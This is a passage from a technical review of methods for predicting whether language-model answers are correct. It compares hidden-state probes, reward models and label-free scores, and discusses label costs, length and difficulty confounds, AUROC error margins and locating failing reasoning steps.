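The answer's score $R$ is a weighted average of the token rewards. If three tokens have rewards of 1, 1 and −2 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is −1.4, although the plain average is 0. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $u$, $v$, $b$ and $c$ so that $\sigma(R)$ is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. In the examples Guo and colleagues show, the most extreme contributions come from numbers, mathematical symbols, and words such as "answer".

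For Llama-3.1-8B, $h_t$ joins 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters. Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each model and dataset, on eight answers to each of 6,000 questions. They used it to pick one answer from 4, 16 or 64 samples, and compared it with six reward models that read the text and have about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also retrained one of those reward models, EurusRM-7B, on the same kind of data as SWIFT. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over three solving models and the three sample sizes.

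| Dataset | Best of six existing reward models | EurusRM-7B, retrained | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

The retrained model is the fairer comparison. It closes almost all of the gap with SWIFT on CoinFlip and most of it on GSM8K. SWIFT still clearly outperforms it on MATH, AQuA-RAT and code comprehension, so familiar training data can't explain all of SWIFT's advantage. The main results don't include a plain vote, which would have shown whether a user who can generate 64 samples needs a reward model at all.

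SWIFT was almost as accurate with four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers as with all of them, averaging 74.5 per cent compared with 74.6 per cent on the three mathematics sets.

### Gnosis: hidden states and attention over the whole answer

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, December 2025) introduces Gnosis, a probe with about 5 million parameters designed to take in the whole question and answer, however long. It shrinks the last layer's hidden states to a fixed number of positions (for example, 192) and each head's attention weights to a fixed grid (for example, 256 by 256). One small network summarises the hidden states, another summarises the attention, and a third combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right.

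The training set has about 14,000 competition mathematics problems with two answers each, and 40,000 trivia questions with one answer each. A program labelled these answers by checking them against reference answers. For the largest model tested, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, generating the data and training the probe took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, which learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. The table shows AUROC for answers by the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. For the last column, they trained Gnosis on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and used it to judge the larger model's answers.

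| Questions | Skywork reward model (Qwen3-8B) | Gnosis | Gnosis trained on Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Gnosis beat Gemini in nine of the twelve combinations of four solving models and three kinds of question. Gemini did better on trivia answers from the smallest model and on mathematics and academic answers from gpt-oss-20b. Judges have improved a lot since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a current model would be harder to beat. The Skywork models are also a weak test of text-reading verifiers in general, because they learned which responses people prefer rather than which answers are right.

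The MMLU-Pro result is probably the most relevant to the company, since Gnosis was not trained on those questions. Its AUROC there was 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the solving model. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which takes no extra computation, scored 0.65 to 0.74, and CoE, which uses the path of the hidden states, scored 0.52 to 0.61. Training on labels therefore gave a large improvement over CoE but a much smaller one over token probabilities.

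Reading the whole answer seems to help. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe that read only the final answer token scored 0.86 on mathematics, 0.71 on trivia and 0.69 on academic questions, while Gnosis, which reads the whole answer, scored 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80. Gnosis also reached nearly its full accuracy after the first 40 per cent of an answer, so a user could stop a failing solution early.

Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds per answer, compared with 930 for the Skywork model on answers of up to 12,000 tokens. The 25-millisecond figure probably doesn't include storing the attention weights, which HeadEntropy also needs. For a text of 12,000 tokens, a single head produces a grid of 144 million weights.

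### HSRM: one hidden state per reasoning step

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) uses a much smaller input, keeping only the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. It detects the steps from line breaks and represents each solution as a sequence of at most 100 vectors. A small transformer with about 2 million parameters then scores the sequence.

Of the 820 training questions, 500 came from GSM8K, 150 each from MATH and OlympiadBench, and only 20 from AIME. Each question had 64 sampled solutions, which a program marked first. A language model given the gold answer then rechecked the solutions the program had not accepted. It changed about 3 per cent of all labels, nearly always from "wrong" to "right".

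Training compares right and wrong solutions to the same question. For a right solution with score $s_i$ and a wrong one with score $s_j$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

HSRM's training loss is 0.31 if the right solution scores one point higher than the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for one question doesn't change it. Training therefore doesn't push HSRM to score hard questions lower than easy ones, and a company couldn't rely on it to decide which of 1,000 answers to hold back. LiLaVe, SWIFT and Gnosis learn to predict each answer's label separately, which suits that task better.

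The main text-reading baseline was EORM, a 55-million-parameter verifier that Li and Zhu trained on solutions from the same models. When each verifier picked one of eight solutions, HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of 16 combinations of Qwen3 model and dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three Llama models. The last column gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct solution among the eight.

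| Solving model and dataset | EORM | HSRM | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 48.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85.2 | 88.3 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 26.5 | 30.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 43.4 | 47.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 52.3 | 56.8 | 87.1 |

Li and Zhu also compared HSRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K but did worse on the harder sets, especially AIME.

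Much simpler scores did almost as well, though. For each combination of Qwen3 model and dataset, Li and Zhu compared HSRM with the best of several untrained scores, such as the total log-probability of the text or a preference for the shortest solution. HSRM was better in 12 of the 16 cases and worse in two, but its average lead was only 0.6 points. The comparison favours the simple scores, since a user would have to pick one in advance, but such a small lead is still a weak reason to collect thousands of labels. As with SWIFT, the comparison doesn't include a plain vote.

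Li and Zhu report AUROC within each question, which measures only how well a score ranks attempts at the same problem. In one set of runs with the Qwen3 models on MATH, this AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.60. LiLaVe's AUROC of 0.88 on MATH came from answers to different questions. The methods and solving models differ, but a gap this large suggests that much of LiLaVe's AUROC comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among several attempts at the same problem.

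When a model writes a long deliberation before its answer, the probe works better if it reads only the steps after the deliberation. This raised the within-question AUROC from 0.67 to 0.74 for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.67 to 0.88 for Qwen3-4B. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the deliberation may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects.

### Predicting success before the model answers

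A probe can also make its prediction before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the question, found the direction $w$ from trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects. They compared the probe with two baselines, the model's stated confidence when asked and a classifier whose only input was an OpenAI embedding of the question. The table gives AUROC averaged over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

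| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Hidden-state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the hidden states. Its fitting method was more flexible, but the result still shows that much of the prediction can come from the wording of the question alone. The hidden states did much better on the new factual subjects, which is good evidence that they contain information about what the particular model knows. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also tended to have the lowest scores. On GSM8K, every method was close to guessing.

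Finding the direction takes little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results with 160 labelled questions, and they did as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540.

Di Cicco (2026) applied the same idea to programming in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and its first program passed the tests on 40 per cent of them. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted whether that program would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881.

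Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the probe might only have measured prompt length. Di Cicco found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and that more flexible models of length did no better. Di Cicco also fitted each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers to prompt length, subtracted the part that length predicted, and trained the probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the result.

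The control does not rule out other explanations for the probe's success. LiveCodeBench grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well the grade alone predicts success. The study also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, so the model would usually fail a task that needed a longer answer, even if it could otherwise have solved it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that the hidden state at the same position predicts the length of the coming answer. The probe may therefore succeed partly by predicting which answers will be cut off.

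The reported margin of ±0.008 is also too narrow, because it reflects only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard approximation based on the 178 passes and 266 failures gives about ±0.03 for a new set of tasks.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested hidden states slightly later, 48 tokens into the reasoning. They predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens. Across questions, though, the hidden states did not beat every method that used only visible information. They still carried some signal for comparing two answers to the same question.

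A probe that sees only the question can't be used to compare attempts at answering it, because every attempt starts from the same hidden state. It is useful for sending difficult questions to a person or a stronger model before generating an answer.

### Why the probe can be so small

A verifier that reads text needs a large network to extract a solution's meaning before judging it. A probe can be smaller because it starts from the solving model's hidden states, which already encode most of that meaning. Li and Zhu tested this on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B. A network of 2.6 million parameters trained from scratch on the text had a within-question AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. HSRM, which reads the hidden states and has 2.1 million parameters, reached 0.71. Giving a larger network both the text and the hidden states brought no improvement.

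The classifier needs little capacity. When Li and Zhu replaced HSRM's transformer with a simpler network of 0.4 million parameters that averages over the steps, accuracy hardly changed. Guo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each solution to a MATH problem, compressed the average to 50 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to separate right solutions from wrong ones. It classified about 80 per cent of solutions correctly at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which solves roughly half the problems.

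Part of the signal may reflect which answer the model is about to state rather than whether that answer is correct. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of different solutions to the same problem, just before each solution's answer. The hidden states were more alike when both solutions were correct than when at least one was wrong. But correct solutions all lead to the same answer, and wrong ones often don't, so some of that similarity would appear even if the hidden states contained no information about correctness.

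The parameter counts also exclude the model that produces the hidden states. Getting those states takes almost no extra compute when the user's own model has just written the answer, but if they have to be recomputed, the "2-million-parameter verifier" also needs a pass through a model with billions of parameters.

### What the probe gives up

A probe works with only one model because its weights correspond to particular positions in that model's vectors. Another model arranges its vectors differently or uses a different length (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, 2,560 in Qwen3-4B). Changing models therefore means sampling new answers, marking them and training again. Even with the same model, a probe may not carry over to new kinds of question. A reward model that reads text can be run on any model's answers, though its accuracy may suffer.

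The user also needs access to the hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide. Guo and colleagues trained a version of SWIFT on the scores a model gives to the words in its vocabulary, which some services have partly exposed. This version averaged 52.8 per cent on MATH, compared with 57.5 for the one trained on hidden states, and about the same as the best of the six existing reward models.

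A more practical solution is to have an open model read the finished answer and use that model's hidden states instead. Piotrowski and colleagues did this with answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Across the five benchmarks, LiLaVe's AUROC on Phi's answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 when it was trained on Llama's hidden states, and from 0.78 to 0.96 when it was trained on Phi's own. Using Llama's hidden states never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.02, and on GSM-Symbolic it raised the AUROC by 0.04.

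One can also ask the reading model for a judgement and take its hidden state just before it replies. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains probes at that position to predict whether a program is correct and, separately, whether the model's verdict on that program is correct.

The result with Phi's answers makes it less likely that LiLaVe depends on signs of uncertainty found only in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Llama had no access to Phi's activations, so whatever the probe detected in Llama's hidden states must have come from the question and the text of the answer. The company could therefore use a probe to score answers from a closed model by running an open model once over each answer. It would still need a few hundred to a few thousand labelled answers to train the probe.

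## Checking that a score tracks correctness

A published AUROC was measured on particular models and questions, so the company should test a score on its older batch of questions before relying on it. It should also test simpler signals, such as token probabilities or answer length, on the same answers, because these may explain most of the result. If the score is described as label-free, the company should check how many labels went into designing it.

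### Counting the labels behind a score

A score with nothing to train can still need labels to set its direction, its weights and its threshold.

A score's direction is whether high values go with right answers or wrong ones, and a user needs labelled answers to check it. In the tests of Circe by Miao and colleagues, several of the competing scores tended to be higher for wrong answers. When Qwen2.5-14B estimated the chance that its own answers to mathematics problems were right, the AUROC was 30.1. Reversing the ranking would give 69.9, compared with 62.0 for CoE-C on the same answers. EigenScore had an AUROC of 41.7 with Mistral-7B, and CoE-R had already ranked answers in the wrong direction on Qwen1.5-7B in its original tests.

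Miao and colleagues set aside a labelled fifth of each benchmark to choose Circe's two weights for each domain. They tried 5,151 combinations and kept the one that most often beat the strongest competing score across five models and three measures. No step updates the model or trains a classifier, so they accurately call Circe "training-free", but a user with a new kind of question and no labels has to guess the weights. The guess may not need to be very good, because in three of the four domains a wide range of weights gave nearly the same AUROC. Weights chosen on text also worked on geometry problems with diagrams, where Circe scored 71.3 and CoE-R 65.9.

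Other methods use more labels than their descriptions suggest. The tuned version of internal consistency fits a weight for every layer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) scores answers along the direction from the average wrong hidden state to the average right one, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. It describes this method as needing fifty labelled examples, but each example is a question with one right answer and usually three wrong ones, which makes about 200 labelled answers. Armstrong and colleagues also used a fifth of the held-out questions to choose the layer, and these are not counted in the fifty.

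Finally, abstaining requires a threshold. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of methods for detecting false output, notes that uncertainty scores typically need their thresholds calibrated, and recommends that comparisons report both the calibration and the source of supervision. Miao and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that get through when the threshold is low enough to keep 95 per cent of the right ones. For Circe, that share averages 64 per cent in mathematics and 86 per cent in knowledge. If 700 of the company's 1,000 answers were right, the mathematics figure would mean sending out 665 right answers and about 192 wrong ones, which would raise accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent. The knowledge figure would raise it only to 72 per cent.

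### Testing on the right kind of answer

Miao and colleagues also compared Circe with two trained probes, ITI and MIND, on answers by Llama-3-8B. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 48.1 | 48.4 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| MIND | 52.0 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 45.8 |
| CoE-R | 57.2 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 60.2 |
| Circe | 62.9 | 76.1 | 79.8 | 66.3 |

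Both probes perform close to chance, but neither was trained on labelled examples of Llama's own answers. ITI was trained on the ready-made candidate answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MIND on labels generated automatically from Wikipedia. Circe's weights, by contrast, came from labelled questions in GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. The table therefore shows that these two probes transfer badly, but it doesn't show that labels are useless, because neither probe was trained on the task at hand. ITI fails even on TruthfulQA, where it had seen the questions but not answers of the kind it had to judge.

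Probes do much better when the training and test answers come from the same source. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained a logistic regression on hidden states from the end of Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning on the GSM8K training questions, then tested it on the test questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and was 0.87 at the best layer. The average is the safer figure because the best layer was identified from the test results. Circe's 0.76 on GSM8K comes from a slightly older Llama model and a different prompt, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labels from the target task help.

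It is hard to predict how well a probe will work on tasks it was not trained on. Gnosis clearly beat CoE on academic questions outside its training data, while GRACE's discriminator lowered accuracy when it was trained on one set of school arithmetic problems and applied to another. Armstrong and colleagues tested transfer more systematically. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, to find a direction, then used that direction to choose answers in other multiple-choice tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option whose words the model gives the highest probability.

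| Test | Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (MMLU) | ARC-Challenge | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | ARC-Challenge | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The direction also helped on other science questions but hurt results on HellaSwag. On TruthfulQA, a direction found from TruthfulQA itself gained three to nine times as much as this one. In most of the models, the directions for different tasks were almost perpendicular, so there seems to be no single direction for "correct" that works across tasks.

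A change in the form of the answers can also stop a score from tracking correctness. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the science direction to pick one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's single greedy answer and 46.7 per cent for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the result to format, because the direction came from short answers such as "Photosynthesis" and the model wrote full sentences. The company should therefore test a score on answers that its own model wrote in its usual format, even if a public benchmark already has labels.

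### Comparing the score with plain outputs

A hidden-state score may do well only because it reflects information that the output already gives away. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{outputs and hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{outputs}).$$

The output baseline uses five kinds of information: the chosen answer, its length and format, its full text, the question, and confidence signals, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Each kind has its own logistic regression, and a final regression combines their results. Hidden states were added as one more input to the final regression, so the versions with and without them learned from the same labels.

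The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model was given a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to name its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
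| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the identifier task, hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.944, but the outputs alone gave 0.989. The task is unusual, though, because the label depends only on whether an identifier exists, and the same identifiers could appear in training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier reached 0.983, perhaps by memorising which ones were real.

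The multiple-choice results are more informative. The gains are modest but clearly above zero. Hidden states alone did slightly better than all the outputs combined, so a user who can read the hidden states might skip the repeated sampling.

The gain from hidden states also depends on the classifier and on how much of the model's response the baseline is given. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues gave the baseline only the text of the chosen option, the apparent gain rose from 0.039 to 0.060. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network on Qwen's hidden states reduced the multiple-choice gain from 0.029 to 0.005.

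The larger gains that Armstrong and colleagues report are hard to interpret. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, their hidden-state direction beat the model's own probabilities by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge and by about 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. But their baseline scores the words of each option separately, without showing the model the other options, so the probabilities depend on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right. A fairer baseline would list all the options and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, which is one of the signals Li and colleagues included. Much of the gain may come from the poor baseline, with which Qwen2.5-7B got only 48 per cent of the ARC questions right, compared with 80 per cent using the direction.

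*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that, across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60 per cent of the signal from probes. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

Another useful baseline is to ask the model whether a statement is true. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), this mostly did better than CCS and MIND, although its results varied with the prompt.

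Hidden states can still hold information that a language model's output lacks. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found this in a different task from judging answers. It used a linear model, trained on a few dozen labelled examples, to estimate economic statistics from hidden states. The linear model's estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language model wrote, especially for less common statistics.

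An average gain also may not show where hidden states help most. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) reports that detectors based only on output confidence catch few of the errors that a model makes with high confidence. The company could therefore test the score separately on the model's most confident answers.

### Ruling out length, format and difficulty

Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this in nearly all the reasoning models it examined, and the pattern held well below the length limit, so truncated answers can't be the only cause. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often matched or beat more elaborate detectors. Any new score should therefore predict correctness better than the answer's token count does.

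A correlation between a score and length doesn't prove that the score measures length. If wrong answers are both longer and lower-scoring, the two will be correlated anyway. *The First Token Knows* (2026) deals with this by computing a partial correlation, which removes the part that correctness explains:

$$r_{sl\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sl} - r_{sc}\,r_{lc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{lc}^2)}},$$

where $s$ is the score, $l$ is length and $c$ is correctness. Suppose the score has a correlation of −0.16 with length and 0.45 with correctness, and length has a correlation of −0.30 with correctness. The partial correlation is then only −0.03. The paper's score, which uses the model's confidence at the first token of the answer, gave results like this on one trivia set, where correlations of −0.13 to −0.16 shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On a second set, two of the three models kept a correlation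 of about −0.17, so length still had some influence there.

The company wants to know whether the score separates right from wrong answers of similar length. The simplest test is to sort the answers into length bands and compute the AUROC in each. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector based on hidden states. The detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in four equal bands, higher than an external judge's in every band. In the longest tenth of the answers, the detector scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but there were only 31 answers, too few to show which was better.

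Length can also predict errors without affecting a score. In one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of responses with errors rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth to 85 per cent in the longest. The uncertainty scores tested did not consistently depend on length. In such a case, adding length to the score might improve it.

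A dataset's format can also reveal which answers are correct. *PARALLAX* (2026) examined six widely used datasets for detecting false output. In four of them, the model reads prewritten answers instead of generating its own (teacher forcing), which inflated AUROCs by as much as 0.43. The right and wrong answers may come from different authors, so a detector could do well by recognising the author. Once the study controlled for this, most established detectors fell to near chance. Two trained probes still reached 0.91 on one dataset, but on another every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

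A signal can be consistent across questions and still be useless for judging correctness. Armstrong and colleagues first computed a direction by comparing right answers with no answer at all. This direction was several times more consistent from question to question than the one that separates right answers from wrong ones, but it mostly marked whether an answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B, using it to choose among four options gave the right answer 27.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

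Difficulty is the hardest of the three to rule out, because a score that tracks difficulty also predicts errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used questions from three categories, with accuracies of 62, 33 and 20 per cent. In its strongest comparison, adding hidden states to a simple classifier that already had each question's category improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points overall. Within two of the categories, the changes were +3.0 and −2.5 points. All three changes are smaller than the typical variation between parts of the data. The paper contrasts this with predicting whether a model will refuse to answer. The model itself decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must carry some trace of that decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world of which the model may have no internal record.

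Long reasoning gives both probes and simple text-based methods more information to use. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in long-reasoning mode. A probe trained on whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. After the researchers adjusted the probe's scores for length, difficulty, the source of the problem and the form of the answer, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. So the probe detects something beyond these shortcuts, but they account for part of its original performance.

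When attempts at the same problem appeared in both training and test data, the probe's AUROC rose by less than 0.01, so the leak inflated the headline figure only slightly. This dataset was large, and the leak might have a bigger effect in a smaller one.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Knowing whether an answer is likely to be wrong is enough for the company to decide whether to send it out, but repairing a long solution requires knowing where it failed. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can find that point.

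They cut each wrong solution off after various steps and had the model finish it 8 or 16 times, much as Math-Shepherd does. If $V_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that reach the right answer, the best chance remaining from that step on is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t'\ge t} V_{t'}.$$

The failing step is the first at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or lower. For example, if the shares at steps 0 to 4 are 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0, the solution fails at step 3. The drop to 0 at step 1 doesn't count because the share rises to 0.375 at step 2. The failing step may therefore differ from the first incorrect step.

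This sorts wrong solutions into three groups: those to problems that were out of reach from the start, those that went wrong at a particular step, and near misses that could still have succeeded at the end. The researchers trained one of their probes on solutions from the 4-billion-parameter model, and these groups made up 55, 39 and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probe missed, meaning it put the chance of a right answer at 0.5 or more.

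| Model | Out of reach | Derailed | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 71 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 82 | 47 |

The probe is best at catching near misses, the rarest group. The high miss rates are partly due to the threshold. Most solutions were right, so even a well-calibrated probe will often give a wrong solution more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. A higher threshold would catch more errors but also hold back more right answers. The difference between derailed solutions and near misses is harder to dismiss, because for the larger model it was still 12.5 percentage points after controlling for length, difficulty and the chance of success at the start.

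A second probe, trained on the continuation results, used the same hidden states but tended to score derailed solutions below near misses. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the first probe gave a randomly chosen derailed solution a higher score than a randomly chosen near miss 76 per cent of the time, and the second did so 40 per cent of the time. The first probe's results therefore do not show that hidden states contain little information about derailed solutions. The two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not be the only reason their rankings differed.

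Finding the failing step was much harder than flagging the answer. Failing steps tend to come late, typically about 70 per cent of the way through for the smaller model. This suggests a simple rule that doesn't use hidden states: guess the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. With a fraction of 0.7, the rule picks step 14 in a solution of 21 steps numbered from 0. A guess counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step.

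On the smaller model's solutions, this rule was right 46.9 per cent of the time. A probe trained to find the failing step averaged 46.3 per cent and scored lower than the rule in all ten runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to predict the continuation results, which reached 43 per cent at best, compared with 50 per cent for the rule.

Averaging five of the specialised probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step. The labels are also noisy, since they depend on a few continuations from every second step. For about half of the solutions, a processing problem caused the probe's input for the last step to be taken from an earlier step. A better probe may still succeed, but these results don't support using a drop in a hidden-state score to decide which step to rewrite.

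Sun and colleagues' results on shorter solutions also suggest that the signal is stronger late in a solution. Hidden states from the first two or three steps predicted the final result with an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with 0.83 near the end.

### How many labelled answers a test needs

Many published differences between methods are small enough to be luck. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong answers, is

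$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_0 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

With 100 right answers, 100 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.70, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_0$ is 0.576. The numerator is 0.21 + 4.80 + 8.56 = 13.57, so the standard error is $\sqrt{13.57/10{,}000} \approx 0.037$ and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.77. Eight of the thirteen methods in Circe's mathematics comparison have average AUROCs within that range, so a test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish between most of them.

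The error shrinks slowly as the number of answers grows. It is 0.017 with 700 right and 300 wrong answers, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,350 of each.

Comparing two scores on the same answers gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their AUROCs, because an unusual batch of questions tends to raise or lower both AUROCs together. Li and colleagues resampled their multiple-choice questions many times and recomputed both AUROCs each time. For Llama, this gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.026 to 0.052 around the gain of 0.039. If the two AUROCs had come from separate sets of about 1,750 questions, the interval would have been at least twice as wide and would barely have excluded zero. Reporting a separate error margin for each method can therefore make a real difference look doubtful, and if a paper reports no margins, readers can't judge whether the difference is real.

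The formula assumes that answers are independent, which is wrong when a test includes several attempts at each question. Eight attempts at each of 100 questions provide less information than one attempt at each of 800. Li and colleagues accounted for this in the identifier task by resampling questions together with all their answers, and the company should do the same.

Checking the direction of a score takes far fewer labels than comparing two good methods. If a score's true AUROC were 0.30, a test with 20 right and 20 wrong answers would give an AUROC below 0.5 about 99 times in 100. For a milder reversal, such as EigenScore's 0.42 with Mistral-7B, the same test would give a result below 0.5 about 82 times in 100. If 70 per cent of its answers are right, the company would need to label about 67 of them to find 20 wrong ones.

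## Counting the costs and choosing a method

For a company with 1,000 answers to score, computing time is a minor expense with nearly every method. Labels usually cost more, because people have to produce or check them. Access can matter most, because the company can't use a score based on hidden states with a language model whose hidden states it can't see.

| Method | Labels | Training | Added running time per answer | Access to the answering model | What to redo for a new model or task |
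|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | None | Almost none | Token probabilities | Check the direction |
| Internal consistency | None, or 500 samples to tune it | None, or one weight per layer | Small, since it reads one token | Hidden states | Recompute each layer's median |
| CoE | None | None | 1 millisecond after generation | Hidden states | Check the direction |
| Circe | A fifth of each benchmark | Search for two weights | 0.67 seconds on a 3.69-second answer | Hidden states, both blocks of each layer, token probabilities | Choose weights for a new kind of question |
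| EigenScore | None | None | Nine extra answers | Hidden states | Set the threshold again |
| STEP | None | None | One pass per reasoning step | Option probabilities | Check the direction |
| Ye and Durrett's calibrator | 32 to 128 gold answers | 2 to 15 numbers | Almost none beyond writing the explanation | Text and probabilities | Refit; write new example explanations for a new task |
| GRACE | Gold answers and reference solutions | A network of 340 million parameters | 10 or 20 versions of every step | Text, probabilities and control of each step | New wrong solutions; new reference solutions for a new task |
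| Small probe | Hundreds to tens of thousands of marked answers | Minutes to half a day | 25 milliseconds for Gnosis | Hidden states, sometimes attention weights | Mark new answers and retrain |
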